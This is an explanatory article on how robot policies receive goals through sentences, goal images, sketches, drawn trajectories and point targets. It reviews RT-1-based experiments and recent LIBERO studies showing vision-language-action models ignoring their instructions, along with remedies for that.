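# Telling a robot its goal: language, goal images, sketches, drawn trajectories and points

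## What a goal input is and what it can leave open

A robot policy is a learned function that maps what a robot senses to what the robot does next. A policy that has learned only one task, such as opening a drawer, needs no instructions. A policy that has learned hundreds of tasks also needs a goal as input, because the robot could be asked to do any of them at the same counter with the same cans on it.

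The most familiar form of goal is a sentence, such as "move the apple near the orange". A goal image is a photograph or generated picture of the scene as it should look when the robot has finished. A goal sketch is a hand drawing of that finished scene. A trajectory sketch is a path drawn over the robot's camera image to show how the gripper should move. A point target is one or more pixel positions that mark an object or a place. Robotics papers usually call these formats "modalities".

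The formats carry different information. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robot arms that take instructions in language, finds that images are well suited to showing arrangements of objects, and videos to showing motion and timing. It finds that language is more compact, easier to edit, and better for expressing relations, preferences, safety requirements and corrections. So a user who replaces a sentence with a photograph gives the robot a slightly different task, because the photograph specifies different details and leaves different ones open.

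### A policy with a goal among its inputs

Such a policy is usually written π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g), where oₜ is the observation at time step t (typically a camera image), g is the goal, aₜ is the action and the vertical bar means "given". The policy outputs a probability for each possible action, given the observations so far and the goal. The robot carries out an action drawn from those probabilities, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats until the policy outputs a stop action or time runs out. In practice, most policies use only a short recent history of images.

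Behaviour cloning is the standard way to train one. People steer the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and the actions. Training then adjusts π until it gives high probability to what the people did. For N demonstrations, each with its own goal gⁿ, training maximises

J(π) = Σₙ Σₜ log π(aₜⁿ | o₁ⁿ, …, oₜⁿ, gⁿ)

where the sums run over all demonstrations n and all time steps t. If the policy gave the demonstrator's actual action a probability of 0.5, that time step adds −0.69 to the total; at a probability of 0.01 it adds −4.6. Training pushes the second kind of term towards the first.

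This sum measures how closely the policy matches the demonstrators, one action at a time, not whether the apple ended up by the orange. When a goal leaves a detail open, the policy therefore follows the demonstrators' habits. Suppose that nine out of ten demonstrators, on hearing "put the apple next to the orange", put it on the left. The policy that maximises J will also put it on the left about nine times in ten, whatever the present user had in mind.

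### Goals taken from what the robot did

The sum also requires a goal gⁿ for every demonstration. Someone has to write the goals if they are sentences, but goal images take less work because they can come from the recording itself.

Hindsight relabelling derives a goal label from what the robot ended up doing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward. The paper gives the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have been a good shot if the net had been further to the right. The algorithm therefore stores each attempt twice, once with its original goal and once with the goal replaced by the state that the attempt reached. In a toy task where the system must flip n bits to match a target pattern, the learner solved the task only up to n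 = 13 without this step, and up to n = 50 with it. There are 2ⁿ patterns, so on a long string a learner without relabelling almost never hits the target and has almost no successes to learn from.

In imitation learning the step is even simpler. The last camera frame of a demonstration becomes its goal image, because the demonstrator brought that scene about. Yao and colleagues point out that any later frame would also work, because an action at time t also demonstrates how to get to wherever the robot was at time t + k. One recording therefore yields many labelled examples without extra human labour.

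When the last frame of a demonstration serves as the goal label, it records everything in view, including things the demonstrator never intended, such as a mug nudged by an elbow joint, the arbitrary height of the gripper, or the afternoon light. Nothing in the label distinguishes these from the intended result.

### The RT-1 robot, its data and its network

Two central experiments on drawn goals, RT-Sketch and RT-Trajectory, use the same robot, the same set of demonstrations and most of the same network. The RT-Sketch policy takes goal sketches as input, while the RT-Trajectory policy takes trajectory sketches. Both build on RT-1, a policy that takes sentences.

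For *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) collected about 130,000 demonstrations in mock-ups of office kitchens over 17 months. They used 13 mobile robots from Everyday Robots, each with a seven-jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper. The demonstrations cover 744 instructions, which vary much more in their objects than in their motions. Of these, 337 have the form "move X near Y", another 130 ask the robot to pick something up, and three ask it to open a drawer.

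The network works as follows.

1. It takes the six most recent camera images, each 300 by 300 pixels. A separate, already trained text encoder turns the instruction into a list of numbers.
2. An image network called EfficientNet-B3, already trained on ordinary photographs, processes each image. The instruction enters inside this network, through so-called FiLM layers, which rescale and shift the image features according to the text. What the network extracts from the picture thus depends on the task.
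3. Each image comes out as 81 tokens, that is, 81 short lists of numbers. A module called TokenLearner compresses them to 8, which makes 48 tokens for the six images.
4. A Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads the 48 tokens and outputs the action. An action has eleven parts: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the base, and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. The network divides the range of each part into 256 bins and picks a bin.

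The whole model has 35 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It had to be small because the robot needs a new action three times a second, and the model must compute each one in less than a tenth of a second.

RT-1 succeeded 97% of the time in tests on more than 200 instructions from its training set. It succeeded 76% of the time on 21 new combinations of familiar verbs and objects, 83% with distractors (objects that have no part in the task) on the counter, and 59% against new backgrounds. A sentence was nearly always enough for tasks the policy had practised, so no other format could have done much better on them. Any substantial benefit from drawings would have to appear on new tasks, in cluttered scenes or where the wording is ambiguous.

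RT-Sketch and RT-Trajectory retrained the RT-1 design on about 80,000 and 73,000 of the demonstrations, respectively. They removed the FiLM layers and fed the drawing into the image network together with the camera images. Little else changed, so comparisons with RT-1 are good evidence about the effect of the goal format, though they cover only one type of arm doing kitchen chores.

Most newer systems start from a larger model, a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text and outputs text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to output robot actions. RT-2, the successor of RT-1, was an early VLA, and *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) describes how it learned from web data and robot data together. Yao and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any policy that models language, images and actions in one architecture, so they count RT-1 as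 well. Because a VLA has already been trained on words and pictures, it may connect "rainbow" with an order of colours even if no demonstrator ever laid one out, but it still has to learn from demonstrations how to move the robot's arm.

### A goal as a set of outcomes

A goal can be treated as the set of states that satisfy it, and it leaves open which of those states the robot reaches. Andrychowicz and colleagues define each goal g by a test, f_g(s), which returns 1 if the state s satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. The test may concern only part of the state. In one of their examples, the state is a point on a plane and the goal fixes only its horizontal coordinate, so every point on a vertical line passes. In their robot tasks, the goal is a position for a box or a puck, and a state passes if the object is within a distance ε of that position, wherever the arm ends up.

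G is the set of outcomes that fit the goal input, and U is the set the user would accept. A goal is underspecified if G contains something outside U, so the robot could satisfy the input and still disappoint the user. It is overspecified if U contains something outside G, so the input rules out results the user would accept. A goal can be both. For example, a photograph might show the wrong orange in the wrong spot, with every crumb on the table in place. An outcome that matched it would disappoint the user, and the photograph also rules out outcomes the user would accept.

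With an underspecified goal, the trouble comes at the end, when the robot has satisfied the input but the result is wrong. If a goal is only overspecified, the user accepts every outcome that fits it, and the trouble comes while the robot is still working. It makes unnecessary movements, disturbs things in the process, or keeps working on a scene that was already good enough.

For a box and a tolerance ε, the test takes one line of code. Nobody can write such a test for "tidy up a bit" or a pencil drawing, so in those cases G has no sharp boundary and includes whatever a sensible reader would agree fits the input. The definitions still apply, but exact counts are possible only in toy cases.

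### An apple, a mug and two oranges

In this invented example, a tabletop is divided into 10 by 10 cells. It holds an apple, a mug and two oranges, all well apart and away from the edges. The user wants the apple in the cell directly to the right of the left orange, wants the oranges left alone, and does not care about the mug. The table below shows how many cells each input allows for the apple.

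| Goal input | Cells that fit | What else the input does |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the apple next to the orange" | 16 | Nothing |
| The same sentence and a point on the left orange | 8 | Nothing |
| Goal image | 1 | Fixes the mug |
| Goal sketch of the apple and oranges, accurate to one cell | 8 | Nothing |
| Sentence and goal sketch together | 5 | Nothing |
| Trajectory sketch, endpoint accurate to one cell | 8 | Fixes a route |

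Each of the two oranges has eight neighbouring cells, counting diagonals, and the sentence does not specify which orange, so the apple could go in any of 16 cells. Tapping the left orange reduces this to eight, but does not specify which side of the orange the apple should go on.

The goal image specifies the apple's position exactly, but it also constrains the mug more than the user needs. Once the apple and the oranges are in place, the user would accept the mug in any of the 97 remaining cells, but the photograph allows only one. If somebody has moved the mug since the photograph was taken, a policy that tries to reproduce the photograph exactly has to move it back.

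If the apple in the sketch may be off by one cell in any direction, its intended position could be any cell in a three-by-three block except the one the orange occupies, which leaves eight. Three of these are one cell too far right to touch the orange, so the sentence excludes them. The sentence allows other cells that the sketch excludes, on the far side of the orange and all around the other orange. Only five cells satisfy both inputs. Neither input is simply a more detailed version of the other, which is the basic argument for giving a robot two formats at once.

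A robot that picked at random among the cells that fit its input would be right one time in 16 with the sentence, one in eight with the sketch and one in five with both. These odds measure only how much the input rules out. They do not predict how often a real robot would be right, because real policies do not pick at random and real drawing errors cluster around the intended spot.

The drawn path has the same error at its endpoint as the sketch, but it also specifies a route. This helps if the user needs the apple to go round the mug and not over it, which none of the other inputs in the table can express. If the user doesn't mind which way the apple goes, the robot may put unnecessary effort into reproducing the route.

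### What to do and how to do it

Unlike the other inputs, the path describes the motion and not just the result. *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced RT-Trajectory, sorts goal formats along two axes. One runs from underspecified to overspecified. The other separates formats that describe only the end state ("what to do") from formats that describe the whole course of events ("how to do it").

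They classify language as underspecified on the end state, because a robot can complete "pick can" with the can in many final positions. They classify a goal image as overspecified on the end state, because it fixes the whole final scene, including background pixels irrelevant to the task, and a full video as overspecified over the entire motion. Their coarse path is meant to fall in between, with enough detail to guide the arm while still letting the policy adapt to what the camera sees.

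The second axis fits the set view if the members of G are whole motions instead of final scenes. The first axis needs a correction, because how well specified a goal is depends on the user as much as on the format. "Pick can" is a perfect instruction from someone who only wants the can off the counter, as a photograph is from someone arranging a shop window. The map of Gu and colleagues therefore describes a tendency across the usual range of household requests, in which sentences often leave out something that matters and photographs often include something that does not.

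A single input can also specify too much in one respect and too little in another. A path drawn on a flat image fixes the route across the picture, whether or not the user wants it fixed. But it does not show whether the gripper should move higher or further from the camera, since both movements run up the image. Gu and colleagues found that this ambiguity led their robot to push an object deeper into the scene when it should have lifted it.

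### Misreading a goal and failing at it

A robot that places the apple neatly beside the right-hand orange has misinterpreted the goal, whereas one that heads for the correct cell but drops the apple on the way has interpreted the goal well enough and failed in execution. Both count as failures in a table of success rates, but they need quite different fixes, because more grasping practice won't help a robot that goes to the wrong orange.

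A robot can misread a goal input for three reasons. The input may lack necessary information, as with the two oranges. It may contain information that the user did not mean as part of the goal, such as the position of the mug. Or the policy may ignore information in the input that the user did mean as part of the goal.

When the goal input lacks information, a better policy cannot fully solve the problem without asking the user, because its inputs do not contain the answer. A policy may also ignore the goal it receives, and the training objective shows how this can happen. If every scene in the training data appears with only one instruction, the camera image already determines the goal, and a policy π(a | o) that ignores the instruction can score as high on J as one that uses it. *Language2Drive* (2026), a study of VLAs that drive cars, offers this as a plausible reason why such models follow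 instructions poorly, but cautions that the behaviour alone does not identify the internal cause. The obvious countermeasure is to train on data that pairs the same scene with different instructions and correspondingly different actions.

Experiments with robot arms fit the explanation. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA with the instructions blanked out and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. This shows that the test hardly required the instructions, but a model that received them might still have used them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested more directly whether a model uses its instruction. It took a model that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket and replaced the instruction with strings like "xxx". The arm still reached for the salad dressing,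 with almost the same movement as before.

Such policies still respond to language. In the tests of *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), altered instructions changed what the robot did by triggering another behaviour from the training data, often not the one requested. In another test, the policy chose the wrong object but followed it accurately when it moved. Its vision and motor control worked, but the instruction had triggered the wrong learned routine.

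Some researchers now score the two kinds of failure separately, but their results disagree on which is more common. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) rates whether a policy had the right intention separately from whether it completed the task. Most VLAs built on a VLM scored 80 to 100% on intention and far lower on completion, which suggests that the main problem is physical execution. *APT* (2026), which proposes a way to pretrain the part of a VLA that generates actions, found mostly language failures. In 20 trials that chained several tasks, π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, failed every time. The researchers attributed all 20 failures to language; in 12 the model attempted the wrong task, and in 8 it made a mistake within the right task, such as choosing the wrong object. The policy trained with their method succeeded 13 times, with six language failures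 and one physical failure.

Yet in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which compares models on an inexpensive open-source arm, the same π0.5 had the lowest rate of semantic failures but still a fairly high rate of execution failures. These results can all be right, because chained tasks give a policy many chances to start the wrong task, and a cheap arm gives it many chances to make execution errors. The split between the two kinds of failure depends on both the policy and the test, so a figure for one robot on one set of tasks does not carry over to another.

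Some failures are also hard to classify. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) reports some cases in which the robot put the right object slightly off its target, which is imprecision. In others, it moved the wrong object to the right place. For example, it put an orange beside the green can, where the sketch showed a different object. The policy had followed the sketch's layout correctly but misidentified the object.

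## Language instructions

RT-1 condenses the whole instruction into one list of numbers, which its FiLM layers use to adjust the image features. The image network has many channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. For each channel c, a FiLM layer computes

x′_c = γ_c(ℓ) · x_c + β_c(ℓ)

where x_c is the channel's response, ℓ is the instruction, and γ_c and β_c are numbers that the layer has learned to compute from ℓ. If a channel responds to round orange things, "pick orange" might double its response and "pick can" might push it close to zero.

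A VLA splits the sentence into words or word fragments and the image into patches, turns each piece into a token, and feeds all the tokens to one Transformer. The Transformer can then combine the token for "left" with the token for "cup" and with the patches that show cups. Some VLAs also output actions as tokens. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from PaliGemma, a VLM with three billion parameters, and adds 512 tokens to its vocabulary to represent robot arm movements.

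They also compared the two designs on a wheeled robot that follows directions such as "Move along the wall on the left". The VLA did better on every type of instruction. The FiLM network coped with requests that involve only an object or a simple turn, but struggled with more complex ones. But the VLA had the benefit of pretraining on images and text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from reading the sentence as tokens.

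### Where the training sentences come from

RT-1's training data contain roughly 175 demonstrations per instruction. The instructions are short and follow a few patterns, which makes them easy to write and to learn from, but it also means the policy has seen very few of the ways a person might phrase the same request.

In *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to pick up cups and pour from them, using program-generated instructions. The arm succeeded in 84% of the pick-and-pour sequences when the instructions came from the program, and in 64% of tasks when people phrased the requests freely.

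A VLM can also write the sentences after the robot has moved, which is hindsight relabelling in words. Glossop and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe recordings of robots driving. Eleven human judges rated about 60% of a sample of these descriptions as correct. The model usually named the right objects but often misdescribed how the robot moved relative to them. For example, it described the robot as driving along a path when the robot had left it.

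More varied wording would not be enough, though, where the camera image already gives the task away. Glossop and colleagues express what the sentence adds as the mutual information between action and instruction, given the observation:

I(a; ℓ | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | ℓ, o)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose that demonstrators performed ten tasks equally often in one scene, and that each task begins with a different movement. Without the instruction, the uncertainty about that first movement is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The instruction removes all of this uncertainty, so it provides about 3.3 bits of information. If the demonstrators performed only one task in that scene, the instruction provides no information. When a policy learns to ignore its instructions for this reason, researchers call it posterior collapse.

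### What a sentence leaves open

The most obvious detail a language instruction can leave out is which object the user means. On a table with three identical white cups, "pick up the white cup" could mean any of them. Sundaresan and colleagues gave RT-1 ambiguous requests when they compared sentences with drawings. Adding a word such as "left" often identifies the intended object, if the policy has learned to use that word.

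Exact placement is harder to describe in words. "Put the corn on the plate" allows any spot on the plate, with the cob pointing in any direction. A user could add "near the rim, with the thick end towards the window", but each extra phrase takes effort and still leaves a range of positions.

A sentence may also leave out the manner of the action. "Pour the contents into the small red bowl" does not specify the speed, or whether a little should stay in the cup. Users can state such details if they think of them. The policy of Stepputtis and colleagues had to pour differently for "some" and for "everything". It found the bowl by scoring each object in view against the sentence, but the chosen object contained no information about quantity. The network therefore received the sentence a second time, along with the chosen object, before computing the movement.

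People giving instructions usually don't say what a robot must not disturb. Someone who asks, "Bring me the red cup from the kitchen counter" doesn't mention the wine glass in front of it, because another person would know not to knock it over. The request gives a policy trained by behaviour cloning no information about the glass, so the policy avoids it only to the extent that its demonstrators avoided similar objects.

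### What words can express and pictures cannot

A sentence takes almost no effort to give. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that the word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. The word can be short because speaker and listener already know what a car is. To provide a goal image, someone must also arrange or generate the finished scene first, whereas a user can ask for a tidy table while it is still a mess.

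Language can express goals that no single picture can show. "Put the fruit in the bowl" names a category, so it also covers pears bought after the user gives the instruction. "If the milk is open, put it in the fridge" makes the goal depend on a fact the user may not know yet. "Don't touch the glass" rules out certain movements even if the final scene would look the same. Yao and colleagues give the example "stack the two lightest boxes". To provide a photograph of the finished stack, the user would have to weigh the boxes first.

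Words also let the user revise a request while the robot is working. Yao and colleagues describe someone telling a feeding robot, "I have a trach and have to eat slowly" (a trach is a breathing tube in the throat). The robot can also explain its behaviour in words. With a goal image, the user would have to make a new picture to revise the request, and it is hard to see how a picture could show eating slowly.

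A particular policy may not have learned to use these advantages of language. If no training sentence contained a prohibition, "don't touch the glass" may have no effect, or may even send the gripper to the glass, because the policy has seen the words "touch" and "glass" before.

### When the sentence contradicts the scene

In September 2026, Xie and Alanwar tested whether policies follow the sentence or the scene when the two disagree. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT (a fine-tuned version of the open model OpenVLA), on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks.

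Three of LIBERO's task suites differ in how much the instruction adds to what the robot can see. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the right one. In LIBERO-Object, the robot must pick out a particular object, but each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so a policy can recognise the task from the layout. In LIBERO-Spatial, all ten tasks have the same goal and differ only in where things start, so the instruction adds nothing.

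The researchers started the robot in the scene of one task, A, and gave it the sentence for another task, B, that was also possible there. The simulator checked every task's success conditions and recorded which task the robot completed first. This distinguished a robot that did A despite the sentence from one that attempted B but failed. They also degraded the sentence in steps: a paraphrase, a version with 30% of the words deleted, one with only the content words, one with random letters, and an empty string. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5.

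In the table of main results, "unreadable" means random letters or an empty string. In the unreadable rows, the intended task is B for LIBERO-Goal and the scene's own task for the other two suites. LIBERO-Spatial has no swapped sentences because its tasks share one goal.

| Test | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, swapped sentence: did what it asked | 97% | 0–1% | – |
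| π0.5, swapped sentence: did what it asked | 97% | 28% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT, unreadable sentence: did the intended task | 10–13% | 97–100% | 61–64% |
| π0.5, unreadable sentence: did the intended task | 7–12% | 62–72% | 76–79% |

On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT followed the swapped sentence almost every time. It still did so in 74% of episodes when the sentence contained only content words, and in 67% when words were deleted. When the sentence was unreadable, it fell back on one default task, such as turning on the stove. With ten possible tasks, the default matches the request about one time in ten by chance, which accounts for the 10 to 13% of episodes in which the robot still did the requested task.

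On LIBERO-Object, the same type of policy did the scene's original task in 97 to 100% of the episodes with swapped instructions, even though the new instruction named another object in plain view. A single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all of LIBERO's suites followed the swapped instruction 98% of the time on LIBERO-Goal and never on LIBERO-Object, so the difference between the two suites was not due to separately trained weights.

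π0.5 behaved differently where the two cues conflicted. On LIBERO-Object it did what the sentence asked in 28% of episodes, did the scene's own task in 30%, and completed neither in 42%. It had kept some dependence on the sentence, but not enough to override the layout reliably, and the conflict often left it with no finished task at all. Ignoring a redundant sentence is therefore not inevitable in a VLA, and Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to how the two models were trained.

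The results fit the idea that a policy learns to use a sentence only to the extent that it adds information, but the researchers failed to prove this by changing the training data. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square painted into a corner of every image, one colour per task, so the image also identified the task. If predictability alone determined what a policy uses, the new policy should have relied on the square and neglected the sentence. Instead, it followed swapped sentences 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares, and had not learned to use the square at all.

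Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that either the sentence or the square was enough to fit the data, and OpenVLA learned to use the sentence first because it could already read instructions. This is plausible, but the main finding is still a correlation across three suites of one simulator.

### High scores without reading the instruction

These results explain how a policy can score well on a benchmark and still ignore its instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* points out that LIBERO's standard test repeats the training tasks with the same sentences, objects and backgrounds. Only the starting positions change, and the difference is barely visible. A policy that recognises the scene and replays the matching behaviour therefore gets a perfect score.

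In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction entirely. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98.4% of the time with the instruction and 98.2% without it. On LIBERO-Goal, its success rate fell from 97.9% to 10.0%. An average over suites therefore mixes tasks that test language with tasks that barely do. Averaged over four suites, OpenVLA-OFT still reached 69.1% with no instruction, while π0.5 reached 51.7% and its predecessor π0 only 18.5%.

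How a test removes the instruction also affects the success rate. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and π0 succeeded on 43.4% of LIBERO-Object tasks and 2.2% of LIBERO-Goal tasks. When Fang and colleagues gave π0 no instruction, it succeeded on 26.8% of LIBERO-Object tasks.

Two studies disagree about which tasks depend on the instruction. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also blanked the instructions and reported a large loss for OpenVLA-OFT only on LIBERO-Long, the suite of longer tasks. Fang and colleagues found that the model kept 85.0% there but collapsed on LIBERO-Goal. Their result is easier to believe because it agrees with the swapped-sentence experiment, and because LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in one fixed scene, so a policy cannot determine from the camera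 image which one to do.

The earlier example from *LIBERO-PRO*, in which the arm reached for the salad dressing when told "xxx", comes from LIBERO-Object. It shows that the policy did not need the sentence in that scene, but the policy might still use a sentence on LIBERO-Goal.

### New requests in familiar scenes

Instructions that the policy was not trained on are a harder test. Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but changed the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and the arms still tended to reach for the original target.

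Fang and colleagues turned this kind of test into a benchmark called LIBERO-CF, with 50 new but feasible tasks in LIBERO's scenes. It measures separately how often the gripper touches the object named in the instruction and how often the robot finishes the task. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of attempts and finished the requested task in 13.2%. In 60.9% it completed the training task instead. OpenVLA-OFT finished the requested task in 0.4% of attempts and the training task in 78.6%.

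A policy could fail here because it never learned the new movement. To check, the researchers repeated one group of tasks with the old target removed from the table. With the same instructions, average success over three models doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%, and the gripper touched the right object in 64.4% of attempts, up from 39.0%. So the old target had been drawing the arm away in tasks the policy could do. The remaining failures may well come from missing skills or poor recognition.

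The same thing happens on real robots. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical white cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The gripper touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials when they asked for the left one and 30% when they asked for the right one.

*LIBERO-PRO* reports an often-cited drop in success from above 90% to 0.0% when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. Rewording the instruction reduced success much less. Moving the target by more than 0.2 units in the simulator reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero, but this is a failure to locate the object and is weak evidence about language. The combined tasks are better evidence about how policies follow instructions. A policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when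 one instruction combined both.

### New wordings for old requests

Tests with reworded instructions seem to conflict. Fei and colleagues found that rewording lowered their models' scores by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of disturbance and far smaller than the drop from moving the camera. They concluded that the models were largely ignoring the instructions, because a policy that doesn't use its instructions can't be confused by rewording.

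Models that score 97 to 99% on LIBERO-Goal fall to between 46 and 76% on LIBERO-Para, a benchmark of paraphrased instructions, according to the comparison in *CoBoVLA* (2026). *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found a similar range among open models, from 51% to 82%. It also found that the models that cope best with visual changes are not the best at handling new wordings.

Among the LIBERO suites, LIBERO-Goal is the one where policies need the instruction, so unfamiliar wording can hurt their performance there. On the other suites, robustness to rewording can be a sign that the policy ignores the instruction. Xie and Alanwar's paraphrases did no harm even on LIBERO-Goal, where OpenVLA-OFT stayed at 97%, but they varied the wording far less than a benchmark built to collect many paraphrases. The effect of a given wording is hard to predict, so *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and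 Bajcsy, 2026) trains a second model to reword the user's request.

### Making the policy need the sentence

Training data that pairs one scene with several instructions counters this problem, but recording every possible task in every scene would be expensive. Glossop and colleagues instead generate the missing examples from existing recordings. For a robot arm, their method works as follows.

1. A VLM looks at a moment in a recording and proposes another task the robot could have done. If the recording shows "put the corn in the pot" and there is also a plate on the table, it might propose "put the corn on the plate".
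2. Another model turns the proposal into a simple command, such as "move the corn to the plate".
3. A policy already trained on simple commands supplies the movement. It follows them fairly reliably, since the right movement depends closely on the command in every scene.
4. The new sentence and movement join the training data, paired with the original camera image.

The researchers generated 500,000 such examples from 60,000 recordings. On six real tasks with distractors on the table, the resulting policy succeeded about twice as often as one trained on the original data. The latter often wavered between two plausible targets. Without distractors, the two policies did about equally well, as one would expect if the benefit came from following the sentence.

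The generated examples do not have to be perfect. In the driving version of the experiment, success roughly doubled even though human judges accepted only about 70% of the invented instructions. But the method generates no new camera images, so the training data doesn't show how the scene would look well into the alternative task.

A few real demonstrations of the neglected tasks can also help a lot. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of the alternatives. Across four alternative tasks with ten trials each, successes rose from 3 out of 40 with no demonstrations to 8 with one and 22 with two. The exact numbers are uncertain with so few trials, and performance on one of the four tasks fell slightly between one demonstration and two, but the overall trend is clear.

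They also offer a repair that leaves the trained policy unchanged. At each step, the system computes one action with the sentence and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the robot would move its gripper 4 cm left, towards the old target, based on the scene alone, but only 2 cm left when also given the sentence. With ω = 1 it still moves 2 cm left. With ω = 1.5 it moves 1 cm left, and with ω = 3 it moves 2 cm right. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene. Larger values make the movements inaccurate.

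The version that worked best gets the second action from a separately trained policy that takes no language input. It raised π0.5 from 13.2% to 21.7% on LIBERO-CF and increased success on the real robot by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Another method, borrowed from image generators, avoids the separate policy by training one policy with the sentence randomly left out, so that it can supply both actions. This made results worse. On one group of tasks, the gripper touched the named object in only 9.5% of attempts, down from 39.3%, because the policy had become even better at acting without the sentence.

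## Images of the finished scene

Hindsight relabelling provides goal images for training without extra data collection, but a user with a new task needs a photograph of a scene that does not exist yet.

### Where the training images come from

Sundaresan and colleagues relabelled the RT-1 demonstrations with their last frames to train RT-Goal-Image, a policy that served as a comparison for their sketches.

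Other systems take more than one goal from a recording. In *Octo*, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained an open policy on 800,000 demonstrations from 25 datasets, picking each goal at random from all the later frames in the recording. At three frames a second, a 20-second recording has 60 frames, which makes 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs of a current image and a later one. Many of these pairs look almost the same, so they are far less useful than 1,770 separate demonstrations, but they require no extra recording.

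Only 56% of Octo's training data had sentences describing the task. Goal images made the other 44% usable, because the researchers could train on the image alone. When an example had both, they blanked out one at random so that the finished policy would work with either.

In learning from play, people steer a robot among objects without a set task, so there is no instruction to write down. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes how LangLfP, an early system of this kind, cut its recordings into short windows and treated the last frame of each window as a goal image. This labelled a large dataset without human annotators.

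### Getting a photograph when the robot is in use

In two studies, people made the goal image by doing the robot's task themselves first. To test RT-Goal-Image, Sundaresan and colleagues arranged the objects by hand as they wanted them, photographed the result, and set up the starting scene again before the robot began. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an operator perform each test task and used a picture of the outcome as the goal.

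To photograph the finished scene, someone must first arrange it by hand. This is fine in a laboratory, but most users would gain nothing from it unless they wanted the same arrangement again and again. *Flow as Flow* (2026) gives the example of a user who photographs a tidy room once, so that the robot can use the picture after every mess. The same would work for a shop shelf or a tray of tools. But a stored photograph shows one particular place, so a picture of one kitchen's tidy counter is hard to reuse in another kitchen.

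*SAGE* (2025), a system for long tasks, gets its goal images in two ways. For tasks from its training data, it retrieves a real photograph from a library. For new tasks, it uses an image-editing program to alter a picture so that it shows the result. This saves the user the work of providing a goal image, but the editing program's mistakes add to the robot's.

### What a single frame leaves out

Even with a perfect photograph as the goal, the goal test f_g(s) checks only the last state, not the states before it. The final scene still matches the photograph if the robot knocks over a glass and stands it up again, or if it pours the milk before the cereal when the user wanted the opposite order. Some results are also not visible. A closed drawer looks the same with or without a spoon inside, and a tray that already looks clean looks the same after it is wiped.

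A series of photographs can show the order of a task's stages. SAGE's policy receives one image for each stage and moves on to the next when its predicted actions have almost stopped changing. But the images don't specify how the robot should reach each stage, and a policy that considers only one stage at a time can cause problems for the next.

*VaDar* (2026) gives two examples from simulated kitchen tasks in which the result of one stage hindered the next. One robot put a kettle on a tray where it got in the way of the mug that had to follow. Another dropped a pan into the sink in a position where a sponge could not rest on it. This problem is not specific to photographs, and a photograph of the kettle in a good position would have ruled out the first mistake. Detail that looks excessive for one stage may therefore be useful for the task as a whole.

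Conditions and ranges are harder to express with goal images. For a condition, a user would need one photograph for each case and a way to specify which case applies. A user who would accept the apple anywhere in a bowl could photograph ten good positions, but a policy that takes one goal image could use only one of them. A photograph of the finished scene also can't show that an action is forbidden.

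### Pictures compared with sentences

Two well-known experiments compare visual goals with language, with seemingly opposite results. *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) gave a policy either a sentence or a video of a person doing the task, not a goal image. The dataset contained 25,877 robot demonstrations of 100 tasks and 18,726 videos of people doing the same tasks in various homes and offices.

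On a set of training tasks, the policy succeeded 40% of the time when given sentences and 24% when given videos. On new tasks, for which it had no demonstrations, it succeeded 32% of the time with sentences and 4% with videos. With four or five distractors on the table, it did better with video on just one of the new tasks, wiping a tray with a sponge, where it succeeded 28% of the time with the video and 0% with the sentence.

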